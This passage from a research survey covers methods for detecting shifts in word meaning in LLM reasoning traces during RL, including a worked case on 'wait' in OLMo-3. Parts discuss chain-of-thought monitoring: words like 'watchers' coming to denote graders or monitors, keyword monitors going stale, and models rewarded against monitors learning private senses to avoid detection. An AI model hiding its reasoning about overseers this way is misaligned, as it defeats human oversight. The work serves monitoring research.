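The formula in the previous section gives an unchanged word a score of about 0.014 with 30 uses and 0.0014 with 300. With 30 uses, PRT therefore has almost no chance of finding a 5% exchange, and could find a 20% exchange only for an unrelated pair, if at all. With 300 uses, it should easily find a 20% exchange for either pair, but a 5% exchange would score about the same as the noise or lower. SAMD responds more strongly when only a few uses change, so the 5% rows would be good for comparing the two methods.

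Researchers can make this test as large as they want, unlike the historical lists. If a detector finds 80% of the planted words, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 37 words and about 6 with 200.

### What earlier simulations add

Several studies have planted changes in human text. Liu and colleagues drew both of their corpora from the same set of forum posts, so the corpora differed only by chance and by the planted changes. One can do the same with traces by drawing two samples from a single checkpoint and planting the change in one of them. This test is cleaner, but planting the change in the later checkpoint's text shows whether the detector can find it among the changes in style that RL brings.

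Dubossarsky and colleagues added a second word's contexts to a target word while leaving the target's own contexts in place. This made the target more frequent, so they compared it with a control word whose frequency doubled without any new contexts. That control would suit words like "watchers", which became more common as their use shifted. Dubossarsky and colleagues also point out that changes are hardest to detect when the two words are related, and real words often gain senses related to their existing ones.

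*Room to Glo* (Shoemark, Liza and colleagues, 2019) evaluated detectors on changes that unfolded over many periods. Detectors that used the whole series did better than those that compared only its first and last points, and the choice of reference point affected the results. Over long periods, separately trained and aligned vectors did better than vectors trained continuously from one period to the next. Researchers could run a similar test on checkpoints by raising the planted share step by step, from 0% at the first checkpoint to 50% at the last, and checking whether the detector finds the change and dates it correctly.

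In *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data*, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2020) start with text from a single period in which annotators have marked the sense of each use. They simulate change from those senses instead of exchanging words. They consider this more realistic than earlier simulations because a word's existing senses are related to one another in much the same way as its old and new senses.

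Researchers could plant a change with little work by using mathematical traces. "Degree" refers to an angle in geometry problems and to the highest power in problems about polynomials. Researchers could build an early sample in which 90% of uses come from geometry and a late one in which half do. The model would have written every sentence in both samples. But the topic would change along with the sense, so a detector that responds only to topic would pass the test.

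### Why a planted swap is easier to find than drift

An exchanged word appears in sentences written for a different word, so its contexts change abruptly, whereas drift is likely to be gradual. Phan-Tat and colleagues note that historical change often involves uses between two established senses. A model might first write "watchers" for the crowd at a match, then for officials who supervise the match, and only later for whoever grades its answer. Each use is close to the one before, and no group of uses is clearly separate.

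In a planted test, the words around the target also keep their meanings, whereas in real drift "watchers", "reward" and "score" may shift together. This can hide the change from methods that compare neighbours or share context words. A word's meaning may even change while the words around it stay the same, as happened with "shovel" in the Liverpool forum.

A detector's success rate on planted changes is therefore best treated as an upper limit on its success rate on real ones. If it misses half of the 20% exchanges, it will probably miss more than half of the real changes of that size. A harder test would plant changes in the most similar contexts first. Researchers could replace "graders" with "watchers" at an early checkpoint in the sentences where the vectors for "graders" are closest to those for "watchers", then move on to less similar uses at later checkpoints. This would resemble drift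 more closely, although it still changes only one word at a time.

### Training runs with known drift

Detectors can also be tested on training runs whose language is known to have drifted. In experiments published in 2026, a small team produced such runs by raising the sampling temperature during RL. They started from 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models that had learned from R1's traces and trained them mainly on mathematics problems. When they trained the smaller model at a temperature of 1.5 with a small bonus for unpredictable output, its accuracy on school mathematics rose or held steady while strange words became more frequent. At 1.3, or without the bonus, the traces stayed almost normal.

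On a larger set of about 64,000 problems, the drift appeared even without the bonus, and the team couldn't explain why. The strange language remained when they sampled the trained model at a temperature of 1, so researchers testing a detector can sample the drifted run and a normal one at the same temperature and compare them fairly.

The team acknowledges that the models are small and the temperature is unrealistically high. The high temperature also damages the final answers, so the runs can't show anything specific to reasoning traces. The strange words don't seem to help the model solve the problems. They mostly sit between passages of normal reasoning, and the model continues as if they weren't there, so the team concludes that it learned to ignore them.

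The strange items are also hard to use for testing a detector of changed meanings. Many are Chinese phrases or fragments such as "-ves", which have no earlier uses in English reasoning to compare. Others, such as "Illuminate" and "Schedulers", are ordinary words, but they appear as filler and don't seem to have acquired a new meaning. Several of the same items turned up in runs with different random seeds, whereas Sullivan and Koller's runs drifted apart, so high temperature may produce a different kind of drift from ordinary RL.

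These runs are therefore most useful as a check on the whole pipeline. We know that the run at 1.5 drifted and that the control run at 1 drifted much less, but we don't know which words, if any, changed meaning. A detector should flag more words in the run at 1.5 than in the control, including "Illuminate" if the starting model used it often enough to score. If someone reads the flagged uses and finds only filler, the detector has found a change in how the model writes, and we still need planted changes to test whether it can find a change in meaning.

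## Finding out what a flagged word now means

A change score measures how far a word's use has moved. As Periti and Tahmasebi point out, measures such as APD can't identify which of the word's meanings changed, so someone has to read the uses. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Cluster the uses from all checkpoints together, then set aside about 50 late uses that nobody reads yet. In each cluster, read the ten uses nearest the centre and ten others picked at random, each from a different trace.
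2. Compare each cluster's share of uses between checkpoints, separately for each environment (the kind of task or scenario that produced the trace).
3. Write a gloss: a short definition that could stand in for the word in a sentence.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the clusters check the gloss against the unread uses.

The uses near a cluster's centre suggest what its uses have in common, and the randomly chosen ones show how much of the cluster fits that description. If the central uses of "watchers" are all about graders but four of the ten random uses are about spectators, the cluster's share overstates how common the new meaning is.

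Step 2 is needed because a pooled share can change even when the word is used the same way within each environment. Suppose "watchers" means graders in 10% of its uses in games and 80% of its uses in quizzes, at both checkpoints. If the early model writes 90% of its "watchers" in games and the late model writes 50% there, the pooled share for graders rises from 17% to 45%. Giving both checkpoints the same problems doesn't prevent this, because a model can start using a word more often in one environment.

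Checking the gloss against unread uses shows whether it fits more than the examples it was based on. If it fits 45 of 50 unread uses, the true rate of fit is probably between 78% and 97%. The checker should also see some early uses that clearly have the ordinary meaning, because an overly vague gloss, such as "something to do with the task", would fit those too.

### Rating pairs of uses

A reader who knows which uses are late may see a change because they expect one. Diachronic Usage Relatedness (DURel), the procedure behind the 2020 competition's labels for modern languages, reduces this risk by asking people only how related two uses are. In the original study, Schlechtweg, Schulte im Walde and Eckmann (2018), in *Diachronic Usage Relatedness (DURel)*, used this scale:

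| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Identical |
| 3 | Closely related |
| 2 | Distantly related |
| 1 | Unrelated |
| 0 | Cannot decide |

Five linguistics students each rated 1,320 pairs of uses of 22 German words, in random order and without knowing that the study was about change of meaning. For each word, 20 pairs came from 1750–1800, 20 came from 1850–1900, and 20 had one use from each period. Each use was shown with the sentences before and after it. The correlation between two students' ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. The two students with a background in historical linguistics agreed most, but the others agreed nearly as much.

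With $\bar r$ for a group's average rating, leaving out zeros, the study compares the groups in two ways:

$$\Delta_{\text{later}}=\bar r_{\text{late}}-\bar r_{\text{early}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{compare}}=\bar r_{\text{across}}-\bar r_{\text{early}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{later}}$ is negative when a word gains a meaning, because late pairs then mix old and new uses. *Donnerwetter* (thunderstorm) gained one when it also became a swear word. The value is positive when a word loses a meaning, as *Zufall* did when it stopped meaning "seizure" and kept only "coincidence". (One sentence in the paper reverses these signs, but its results follow this pattern.) *Presse* went from meaning the printing press to meaning printed products and their publishers. $\Delta_{\text{later}}$ missed this change because the new meaning became so common that late uses were again much alike. The average rating across periods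 revealed the change, but it also made *Feder* look changed, because that word has several meanings in both periods. Subtracting the early average is meant to correct for this.

Suppose a word in reasoning traces has two senses, and annotators always rate a pair 4 if both uses have the same sense and 2 if they don't. The ratings then depend only on each sense's share:

| Early shares → late shares | Early pairs | Late pairs | Across | Late − early | Across − early | Across − average of both |
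|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: 90/10 → 40/60 | 3.64 | 3.04 | 2.84 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Replacement: 100/0 → 0/100 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| No change: 50/50 → 50/50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss: 50/50 → 100/0 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |

Subtracting the average of both checkpoints is the better choice for traces because it detects every change in the table, while subtracting only the early average misses the loss in the last row. The two-checkpoint version is the corrected APD from earlier, with human ratings in place of cosine distances.

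Twenty pairs per group are too few to detect small changes. Even with perfect annotators, the value of −0.50 in the first row would have a standard error of about 0.26. Sixty pairs per group would reduce it to 0.15. At the competition's pace of about 100 judgments an hour, three people each rating 180 pairs would need more than five hours in total, and longer if the excerpts are long. This is practical for a short list of words but not for a whole vocabulary.

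Annotators will usually give two uses of a word from the same trace a high relatedness rating, so each pair within a checkpoint should come from two different traces. The share of pairs from the same problem should also be equal in all three groups. Otherwise the pairs across checkpoints could look less related only because their subjects differ. Even with the checkpoint labels removed, annotators may learn to recognise late traces if, for example, those traces write "wait" without a comma, so both sets of excerpts should be punctuated the same way.

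*The DURel Annotation Tool* (Schlechtweg, Virk and colleagues, 2023) describes free software that handles much of the work of comparing a word's uses. It randomizes the order of the two uses in each pair and requires new annotators to pass a short test scored against hidden reference answers. It then draws a graph of the ratings and groups related uses. A test for people reading model traces could use words that have kept their ordinary meanings, since nobody has reference answers for words whose meanings have changed.

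### Language models as annotators

The same software lets a model rate the pairs. When XL-LEXEME rated six uses of "arm", the groups separated arms of the sea from the rest but merged body parts with weapons. In a larger trial on 18 Swedish words, its groups' agreement with a lexicographer's averaged 0.343, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Two words scored 1, but eight scored 0 or slightly below. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the groups for any one word are right.

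*Beyond frequency measures* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70b and Qwen3-32b could tell if scientific terms had changed meaning, and described the models as "not stable enough to replace human ground truth". But human annotators agreed with one another no better than they agreed with the models, so part of the difficulty is the task itself. None of the three is a recent frontier model, and newer ones may do better. The study's follow-up split the decision into three yes-or-no questions, asking whether the term belongs to the field, whether it relates to a trend, and whether its meaning is shifting. A similar split would suit reasoning traces, where a new topic can easily be mistaken for a new meaning.

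The main danger in comparing checkpoints is that the annotator's error rate may differ between them. If a model annotator wrongly assigns the new meaning to 5% of early uses and 20% of late ones, the results will show a rise of about 15 percentage points for a word that hasn't changed. One of the model judges that Kou and colleagues tried reversed a trend found in human labels. People should therefore label a random sample from each checkpoint and measure the model's error rate on each sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It makes sense for the model to sort thousands of uses and for people to check the sample that supports the conclusion.

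### Generated definitions

A model can also draft the gloss. In *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation*, Giulianelli, Luden and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model Flan-T5 on dictionary entries with example sentences. For each use of a word, they gave the model the sentence and asked for the word's definition. They then turned the definitions into vectors and labelled each cluster of uses with the definition whose vector was closest to the cluster's average. This saves a lot of reading, since one cluster for the word "word" contained 190 uses.

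Five people judged the labels for 136 clusters from the competition's English data. They accepted 80% of these labels, compared with 68% when the model defined only the most typical use in the cluster. They found neither label satisfactory for 15% of clusters. Agreement between the judges was modest (0.35, or 0.45 after merging some answer categories), so these percentages are approximate.

Labels can also expose bad clusters. For "ball", the method labelled one cluster as a round projectile and another as "a bullet". The first cluster mixed bullets with golf balls and ballpoint pens, and Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that its bullets belonged in the second. The definitions can be used to compute the change score too. Fedorova, Kutuzov and Scherrer (2024), in *Definition generation for lexical semantic change detection*, treated each definition as a sense and compared how often each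 occurred in two periods. On five datasets in three languages, this matched or outperformed earlier methods that group uses by sense without labelled training data.

The drawback for traces is that the model writing the definitions learned to do so from dictionaries. Given a late use of "watchers", it might well produce "people who observe something", which is correct but misses what the word has come to mean in the traces. A definition would help more if the surrounding sentences made a word's new sense plain. An analyst should treat the generated definition as a draft and test it on unread uses, like any other gloss.

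### Comparing the situations a word appears in

Frame semantics describes a word by the situations it takes part in. A frame is a typical situation with its roles. In a commercial transaction, for example, the roles include a buyer, a seller, goods and money. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *ReFRAME or Remain*, used this to detect change of meaning. An automatic parser labelled the frames in each sentence, and they counted every frame that the target word either evoked or filled a role in. Their change score is the JSD between the frame shares in the two periods. JSD is a sum with one term for each frame:

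$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\sum_k \tfrac12\left[p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}\right],\qquad m_k=\frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

This shows where a score comes from. Suppose frames about assessing someone rise from 5% to 30% of the uses of "watchers", while frames about looking fall from 40% to 35%. The first change adds 0.071 to the JSD and the second only 0.001, so a reader should start with the sentences about assessment. The same sum works for clusters, but unlike frames, they have no names until someone reads them.

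In the historical English data, the frames for "prop" shifted from possibility, opinion and building to movement and carrying, as the word's meaning changed from a support to an object on a stage. But the method is much less accurate than the best encoders. Its ranking of the 37 English words correlated at 0.306 with the human ranking, compared with 0.757 for XL-LEXEME. With so few words, the 95% interval for 0.306 runs from about −0.02 to 0.57. When judging whether each word had changed meaning, the method was right for 23 words, while always answering "no change" would have been right for 21.

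Its mistakes are easy to understand, which is an advantage. "Quilt" scored high because later writers described people folding, wringing and leaning into quilts, although the word's meaning hadn't changed. "Ball" rose in the frame for making statements because "say" often appeared nearby.

Phan-Tat and colleagues recommend using frames to interpret and check what neural detectors find, and this is probably the best use of frames on reasoning traces too. The inventory of frames has gaps outside ordinary text, so a frame parser may do badly on equations and half-finished sentences. Researchers would need to check the parser's output on a few dozen sentences first.

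### Asking what each use points to

For "watchers", the most useful question is often simply who the watchers are, because both embeddings and relatedness ratings can miss a shift of reference. OpenAI instead counted how often each of its four words referred to something outside the scenario's story. Researchers can do this for other words with a short list of codes for each use:

- something in the story, such as spectators or an opposing player
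- something outside it that grades, rewards or monitors the model
- something else outside it, such as the user
- no particular entity
- unclear

Coders need the original prompt and the trace up to the flagged word, because one sentence rarely shows what the word refers to. They also need a rule for overseers who are part of the scenario. In OpenAI's survey scenario, the prompt introduces a safety review board. If "watchers" means that board, the use belongs under the first code, even though the board is checking on the model. Coders should record whom the word seems to refer to, whether or not such a watcher exists, so a reference to a hidden grader is still coded as a grader if the task has none.

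At least two people should code the same sample of uses without knowing which checkpoint each came from, and report how often they agree. Suppose they judge that the word refers to an outside grader or monitor in 3 of 30 early uses and 180 of 300 late ones, with 3 early and 30 late uses unclear. The share rises from 10% to 60%. Even if all the unclear early uses referred to a grader or monitor and none of the unclear late ones did, it would still rise from 20% to 60%. The uncertainty is larger than these counts suggest if many uses come from the same few problems.

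The same codes work for words that no detector of changed senses would pick out. One of the o3 traces OpenAI published includes reasoning about whether "they" can tell that the model ran code against instructions. "They" refers to something different in almost every text, so a high change score would mean little. But counting how often it refers to a monitor could reveal reasoning about oversight that a search for "watchers" would miss.

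### The substitution test

If a gloss is right, replacing the word with it should make little difference to the model and should help a human reader. Nobody seems to have run the test proposed below on a word whose meaning changed during RL. Kou and colleagues cite experiments that deleted or inserted words such as "wait", but deleting a word doesn't test a definition of it.

To test the model, researchers would cut traces just after a sentence containing the flagged word and prepare four versions of each: the original and three that replace the word with the new gloss, its ordinary dictionary meaning, or an unrelated word. They should also replace any earlier uses in the trace, since the model could recover the meaning from them. The checkpoint that wrote the traces would then continue each version many times with the same decoding settings.

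Suppose 60 of 100 continuations of the original text discuss how the answer will be scored. When the new gloss replaces the flagged word, 57 of 100 do, and when the dictionary meaning replaces it, 30 do. The difference of 3 could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 7. The difference of 30 is too large to attribute to chance, so the new gloss captures something that the dictionary meaning leaves out. If substituting even the unrelated word made no difference, the flagged word probably had little influence at that point, and the test could not distinguish a good gloss from a bad one.

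A long gloss may also change the model's output because it reads oddly in the sentence. Replacing another phrase with a paraphrase about as long as the gloss would show how much of the difference comes from the odd wording.

In the half of the test with human readers, one group would read the original text and another would read the version with the gloss. Both groups would try to pick the real continuation from several options. If the gloss helps, the second group should choose correctly more often. The test needs both the human half and the model half, because readers might do no better with the gloss even if the model continues the text as before.

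*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest existing experiment. The researchers added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and trained only the vectors for those words, so that each word produced a certain kind of answer when it appeared in a prompt. For example, one word produced single-sentence answers and another flattery. They then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description.

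Across seven kinds of answer, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The model's longer descriptions closed 83%, but the first synonym it offered closed only 25%. A description of a sentence or two may therefore work much better than a single plain word. The test also showed that the description was poor for a word that made the model use "like" very often. The word itself closed 103% of the gap, while its description closed only 32%.

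Asking a model what it means by "watchers" is therefore a quick way to get a candidate gloss, though Hewitt and colleagues warn that such descriptions may be hallucinated. Human readers also matter, because a gloss could pass the model's half of the test without helping a person understand the word. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, one synonym the model gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the phrase also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash. These were trained words in prompts to a small model, so the figures may not carry over to words whose meanings shift during RL.

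### Using a confirmed meaning

A gloss that passes these checks can go into a glossary for readers of the model's traces. Each entry should give the training run, the checkpoints it covers, the environments where the meaning appears, the approximate share of the word's uses that have that meaning, and a few examples. Some entries need several meanings. Defining "Redwood" only as "evaluator", for example, would mislead readers. Each entry also needs a date, since further training can change the word's meaning again.

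The findings also matter for monitors that search traces for keywords. With the invented counts above, if a monitor flagged every use of "watchers", 10% of its flags at the early checkpoint would be references to an outside grader or monitor, compared with 60% at the late one. Someone who had tested the monitor only on the early checkpoint might have discarded it. A word can also change the other way, so that a once reliable keyword produces mostly false alarms. Kou and colleagues recommend measuring what a word indicates at the specific checkpoint in use, and they do this for "wait" with an injected-error test. The old keyword list therefore needs to be checked against a new sample of labelled uses from each new checkpoint before anyone relies on it.

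The change score should not be part of the training reward. OpenAI warns that training against the chain of thought may make a model better at avoiding detection. A model rewarded for low change scores could learn to keep its words in ordinary-looking contexts while using them in a private sense.

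## A worked case: the word "wait" across OLMo-3 checkpoints

Kou and colleagues' study of "wait" appears to be the most complete application of historical linguistics to a model's training, and many of the sampling rules and statistics in earlier sections come from it. They chose the word because many people treat it as a sign of reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent, and reports described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. Some monitoring tools now count these words as signs of doubt.

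At each checkpoint, the study measured how often "wait" occurs, what share of its uses open a sentence, what share have the usual comma, and how its uses divide into clusters of similar contexts. None of these measures needs human labels. A separate test, described below, measures what the word signals. Because the study used a word chosen in advance, it didn't have to correct for searching a whole vocabulary, but it also can't show whether a detector would have picked out "wait" from thousands of other words.

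### Predictions from historical linguistics

Grammaticalization is the process by which an ordinary word or phrase takes on a grammatical function. English "going to" once described only movement and now also marks the future. The linguist Christian Lehmann lists measurable signs: the word's meaning fades, which linguists call bleaching, its position becomes fixed, it binds more closely to its neighbours, and speakers have to use it in certain places. The linguist Joan Bybee attributes the process to frequent use.

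Kou and colleagues expected something similar in RL because it makes every word in a rewarded trace more probable. It therefore reinforces "wait" both when a re-check catches an error and when the step was already correct. After many updates, the word could become a habitual way to begin a re-check, whether or not anything seemed wrong. A reader who took each "wait" as a sign of a problem would then be misled.

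They also considered two other explanations for a rise in "wait". The model might get better at noticing errors and use the word to report them. Or the word might serve no purpose and be one of the accidental by-products described earlier. The count would rise under all three explanations, so telling them apart requires checking when the model writes the word and what happens after it.

### Where the word came from

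OLMo-3's public history makes it possible to look for the word before RL began:

| Stage | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |

Mid-training is a shorter stage after pretraining that uses selected data. OLMo-3's developers included reasoning traces in that data, and these are the likely source of "wait". However, the pretrained model could solve almost none of the problems, so its output may have lacked "wait" partly because it wasn't writing solutions.

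The counts also include uses of "wait" that don't involve reconsidering a step. A panel judged 2 of 27 uses from the pretraining stage to be reflective, and 15 of 27 from after mid-training. If those samples are representative, reflective uses rose from about 0.003 to 2.2 per 1,000 tokens. The increase is still large, but the share after mid-training, 56%, is below the 75% that Kou and colleagues had required before calling these uses reflective.

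Evidence from other models also suggests that the word comes from training data. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces from base models that did not use "wait", and 13 of the fine-tuned models used it. In the 18 zero-RL runs described earlier, only one model started using the word, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the larger runs, reached 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. In the three runs that Kou and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math models, no other expression of second thoughts, such as "hmm" or "hold on", took its place.

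The exception was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the RL model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. The same training recipe on a 14-billion-parameter base gave a rate of 0.04. The smaller base may have learned the habit from its pretraining data but rarely shown it. Its developers haven't said whether that data included reasoning traces.

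These comparisons are observational, since the models differ in many ways besides their data. A small experiment by Kou and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", on 512 correct traces whose sentences open with the word, and the resulting model wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. When they deleted the word from the same traces and fine-tuned again, the rate was 0.03. A few hundred examples are therefore enough to make a small model use the word regularly.

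### What RL did to it

RL-Zero started from a base model that already used "wait" often. *Olmo 3* describes removing overlaps between the RL problems and the earlier training data, so that memorised problems would not distort the results of RL studies. The table compares RL-Zero with OLMo-3 Think, where RL followed supervised and preference training, and with the supervised-only control.

| | RL-Zero | Think | Supervised only |
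|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 → 12.4 | 3.9 → 4.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Share with a comma | 88.9% → 37.5% | 55.0% → 78.2% | 92.1% → 91.7% |
| Usage divergence from the start (JSD) | 0.05 | at the noise floor | not reported |

In RL-Zero, "wait" often lost its comma, and its usage divergence was far above the noise floor of 0.002. About 89% of uses opened a sentence both before and after RL, but those sentences shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. The share of uses that continue a chain such as "Wait, wait" rose from 11.8% to 21.3%. In Think, the comma became more common, but the word's usage did not measurably change.

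The change in how often a model uses "wait" during RL depends on the training recipe as well as the starting model. Kou and colleagues ran their own RL from the same OLMo-3 base, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate of "wait" was 0.81 times the base's, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the released run. The two recipes differ in several respects, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

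The same in-house recipe removed "wait" from the small model that had learned it from 512 traces. After 400 steps, the word didn't occur once in 3.1 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when the length limit was much longer, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that long solutions used "wait" most and earned no reward because they often hit the limit. RL can make an inherited word more common or remove it, so a rise in one run is weak evidence about what another run would do.

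The size of the rise also depends on the task. In RL-Zero, the rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 on school mathematics problems, but only from 0.03 to 0.22 on science questions with worked examples in the prompt. The usage results come only from competition mathematics.

### How much of the usage shift is a change in meaning

Part of the divergence in RL-Zero may come from changes in form, since dropping a comma, repeating "wait", or shortening the sentence can raise a usage score without a change in meaning. Kou and colleagues don't name the encoder or the clustering method in the paper or in the appendices it refers readers to, so readers can't judge from the paper how strongly the clusters respond to punctuation.

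Clusters of a word's uses can follow its form much more closely than its meaning. Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, clustered uses of words whose senses people had labelled. They scored how well the clusters matched groupings by form, such as singular or plural, and by sense, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. With BERT's last layer, the clusters of English words' uses scored 0.389 for form and 0.116 for sense. When they replaced each target word with its dictionary form and left the rest of the sentence alone, the score for form fell to 0.077 and the score for sense rose to 0.158.

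A comma isn't part of the word, so its effect may be weaker, but a clustering that only partly followed the comma could still produce the whole result. Suppose there are two clusters and the word's meaning never changes. If the clusters perfectly separate uses with a comma from uses without one, the fall from 88.9% to 37.5% gives a JSD of 0.22, more than four times the reported value. If one cluster contains 75% of the uses with a comma and 25% of those without, the JSD is 0.049.

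OLMo-3 Think can be used to check this explanation. The comma share changed there too, by 23 percentage points, so the same 75/25 clusters would give a JSD of about 0.010. But the reported usage JSD stayed at the noise floor. If that floor is about 0.002, as in RL-Zero, the comma's effect in Think was at most about a fifth of the expected 0.010. At the same proportion, the comma would account for roughly 0.01 of the 0.05 in RL-Zero. This estimate assumes that the comma affects the clusters equally in both runs, which nobody has checked.

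Repetition could account for more of the divergence. If the clusters perfectly separated uses that continue a chain from all other uses, the JSD would be 0.012. The first "wait" in a chain also has a changed context, so if every chain had two words and the clusters separated both from other uses, the JSD would be about 0.03. The halving of sentence length could also contribute, but there are no figures for estimating its share. These effects overlap, so they can't be added up, but together they could explain most of the divergence.

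The traces suggest some real change in how "wait" is used. Kou and colleagues compared solutions to one problem. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?" and "Wait, that can't be right." The final checkpoint wrote "Wait, but hold on." and "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The base model used the word to question a result, while the final checkpoint also used it to restate values that were already correct. This is a new discourse function, though probably not a sense that a dictionary would list separately. Because the comparison covers only one problem, it doesn't show how common this use is.

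Several analyses would help separate form from use. None appears in the paper, and most need only the existing traces:

1. Plot the usage divergence at every checkpoint next to the comma share. Most of the comma loss came between steps 1000 and 1900, so a shift in usage before step 1000 would have another cause.
2. Put a comma after every "wait" at both checkpoints, reduce each chain to one "wait", then encode and cluster the uses again.
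3. Keep the original text, but weight the final checkpoint's uses so that 88.9% of them have a comma, as at the base. Each use with a comma then counts about 2.37 times and each use without one 0.18 times.
4. Hide the word and compare what a language model would put in its place.
5. Have people sort a sample of uses by function, such as questioning a result, correcting it or restating it, without knowing the checkpoint.

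If the model drops the comma mainly when it uses "wait" in the new way, weighting removes the real change in use along with the change in punctuation. Editing the text avoids this because the new uses stay in the sample. If the divergence falls to the noise floor after weighting but not after editing, the new form and the new use probably appeared together.

*Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings* (2023) supplies a method for the fourth analysis. It masks the target word, collects the most probable replacements in each period and computes the JSD between them, with a correction for frequency. The replacements can also be read directly, and a change from "hmm" to "so" or "thus" would suggest a move from doubt to restatement. Masking the word leaves the comma after it visible, so the punctuation needs to be standardised here too.

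Standardising a word's form does not remove the effects of changes in grammar and topic. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, removed punctuation and reduced words to their dictionary forms before scoring 690 English words across five decades. Their ten highest scores included "banish", "designate" and "mg", while "cell" scored slightly below average in the decade when it gained its phone sense. They concluded that contextual methods often confuse a new sense with a change in the variety of a word's contexts, and mix grammar with meaning. The fifth analysis, in which people read the uses, is therefore still necessary.

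### The injected-error test

The usage score can't show whether "wait" still indicates an error, so Kou and colleagues tested this separately. For each problem, they took a series of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error in it. The checkpoint continued both versions, and they recorded whether a marker of second thoughts appeared within two sentences. A marker after an error counts as a hit, and a marker after correct steps counts as a false alarm. These are the rates for "wait" alone in RL-Zero:

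| | Base | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False alarms | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, turns these rates into two numbers:

$$d'=z(\text{hits})-z(\text{false alarms}),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(\text{hits})+z(\text{false alarms})\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower ones negative. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the word separates errors from correct steps, and is 0 if the word appears equally often after both. The criterion, $c$, is lower the more readily the word appears overall.

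For the final checkpoint, $z(0.737)$ is 0.634 and $z(0.254)$ is −0.662, so $d'$ is 0.634 + 0.662, or about 1.30, and $c$ is 0.01. For the base, the two values are −0.073 and −0.845, so $d'$ is 0.77 and $c$ is 0.46. By the final checkpoint, "wait" had become more sensitive to errors (higher $d'$), and the model used it more readily (lower $c$).

The main outcome, fixed in advance, counted any marker from a longer list that includes "hmm", "actually", "but" and "however". Its $d'$ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and its $c$ fell from 0.11 to −0.24. Kou and colleagues call this a more sensitive but more liberal alarm.

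"More liberal" can mislead, because false alarms on this measure rose only from 34.7% to 37.8%. The two definitions combine to give $c=-d'/2-z(\text{false alarms})$, so a rise in sensitivity lowers $c$ even when false alarms stay the same. The 0.52 rise in $d'$ accounts for 0.26 of the 0.35 fall in $c$, and the rest, about a quarter, comes from extra false alarms.

A monitor needs to know the chance that a step is wrong when "wait" follows it. Suppose 5% of steps contain an error. Using the rates for "wait" alone, the chance of an error when the word follows is 11% at the base and 13% at the final checkpoint, so the word became slightly better evidence. Its absence also became more informative, since the chance of an error when no "wait" follows fell from 3.4% to 1.8%. A monitor that kept using the base's rates would somewhat overestimate the chance of an error when the word is absent, and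 its estimate when the word appears would be only slightly too low.

All the errors in this test are arithmetic mistakes that researchers inserted. The hit rate may be lower for mistakes the model makes itself, since it also generated the reasoning that led to them.

RL after supervised training had less effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, $d'$ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 and $c$ fell from −0.14 to −0.19. Before testing the 32-billion-parameter version, Kou and colleagues predicted that its $c$ would fall, but it rose from −0.20 to −0.05.

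### Predictions that failed

Most of the predictions from grammaticalization did not hold:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The word's position and form become fixed | Failed. The position was already fixed, and the usual comma became rarer in RL-Zero |
| The meaning bleaches, so false alarms rise but sensitivity doesn't | Failed. Sensitivity rose |
| Fewer expressions open revisions, and most revisions have one | Failed. The range narrowed only in RL-Zero, and too few revisions had a marker |
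| "Wait" increasingly triggers a revision even after a correct step | Inconclusive |
| Training penalties control the speed of change | Not tested |
| Monitors that take "wait" literally become less precise | Not tested |

The failure of the bleaching prediction is the most informative, because it counts against the idea that RL turned "wait" into an empty habit. The rise in sensitivity fits the idea that the model got better at noticing errors and reported them. Kou and colleagues take two ideas from grammaticalization, that a marker needs an earlier source and that its form can wear down, but they don't claim that RL is a form of it.

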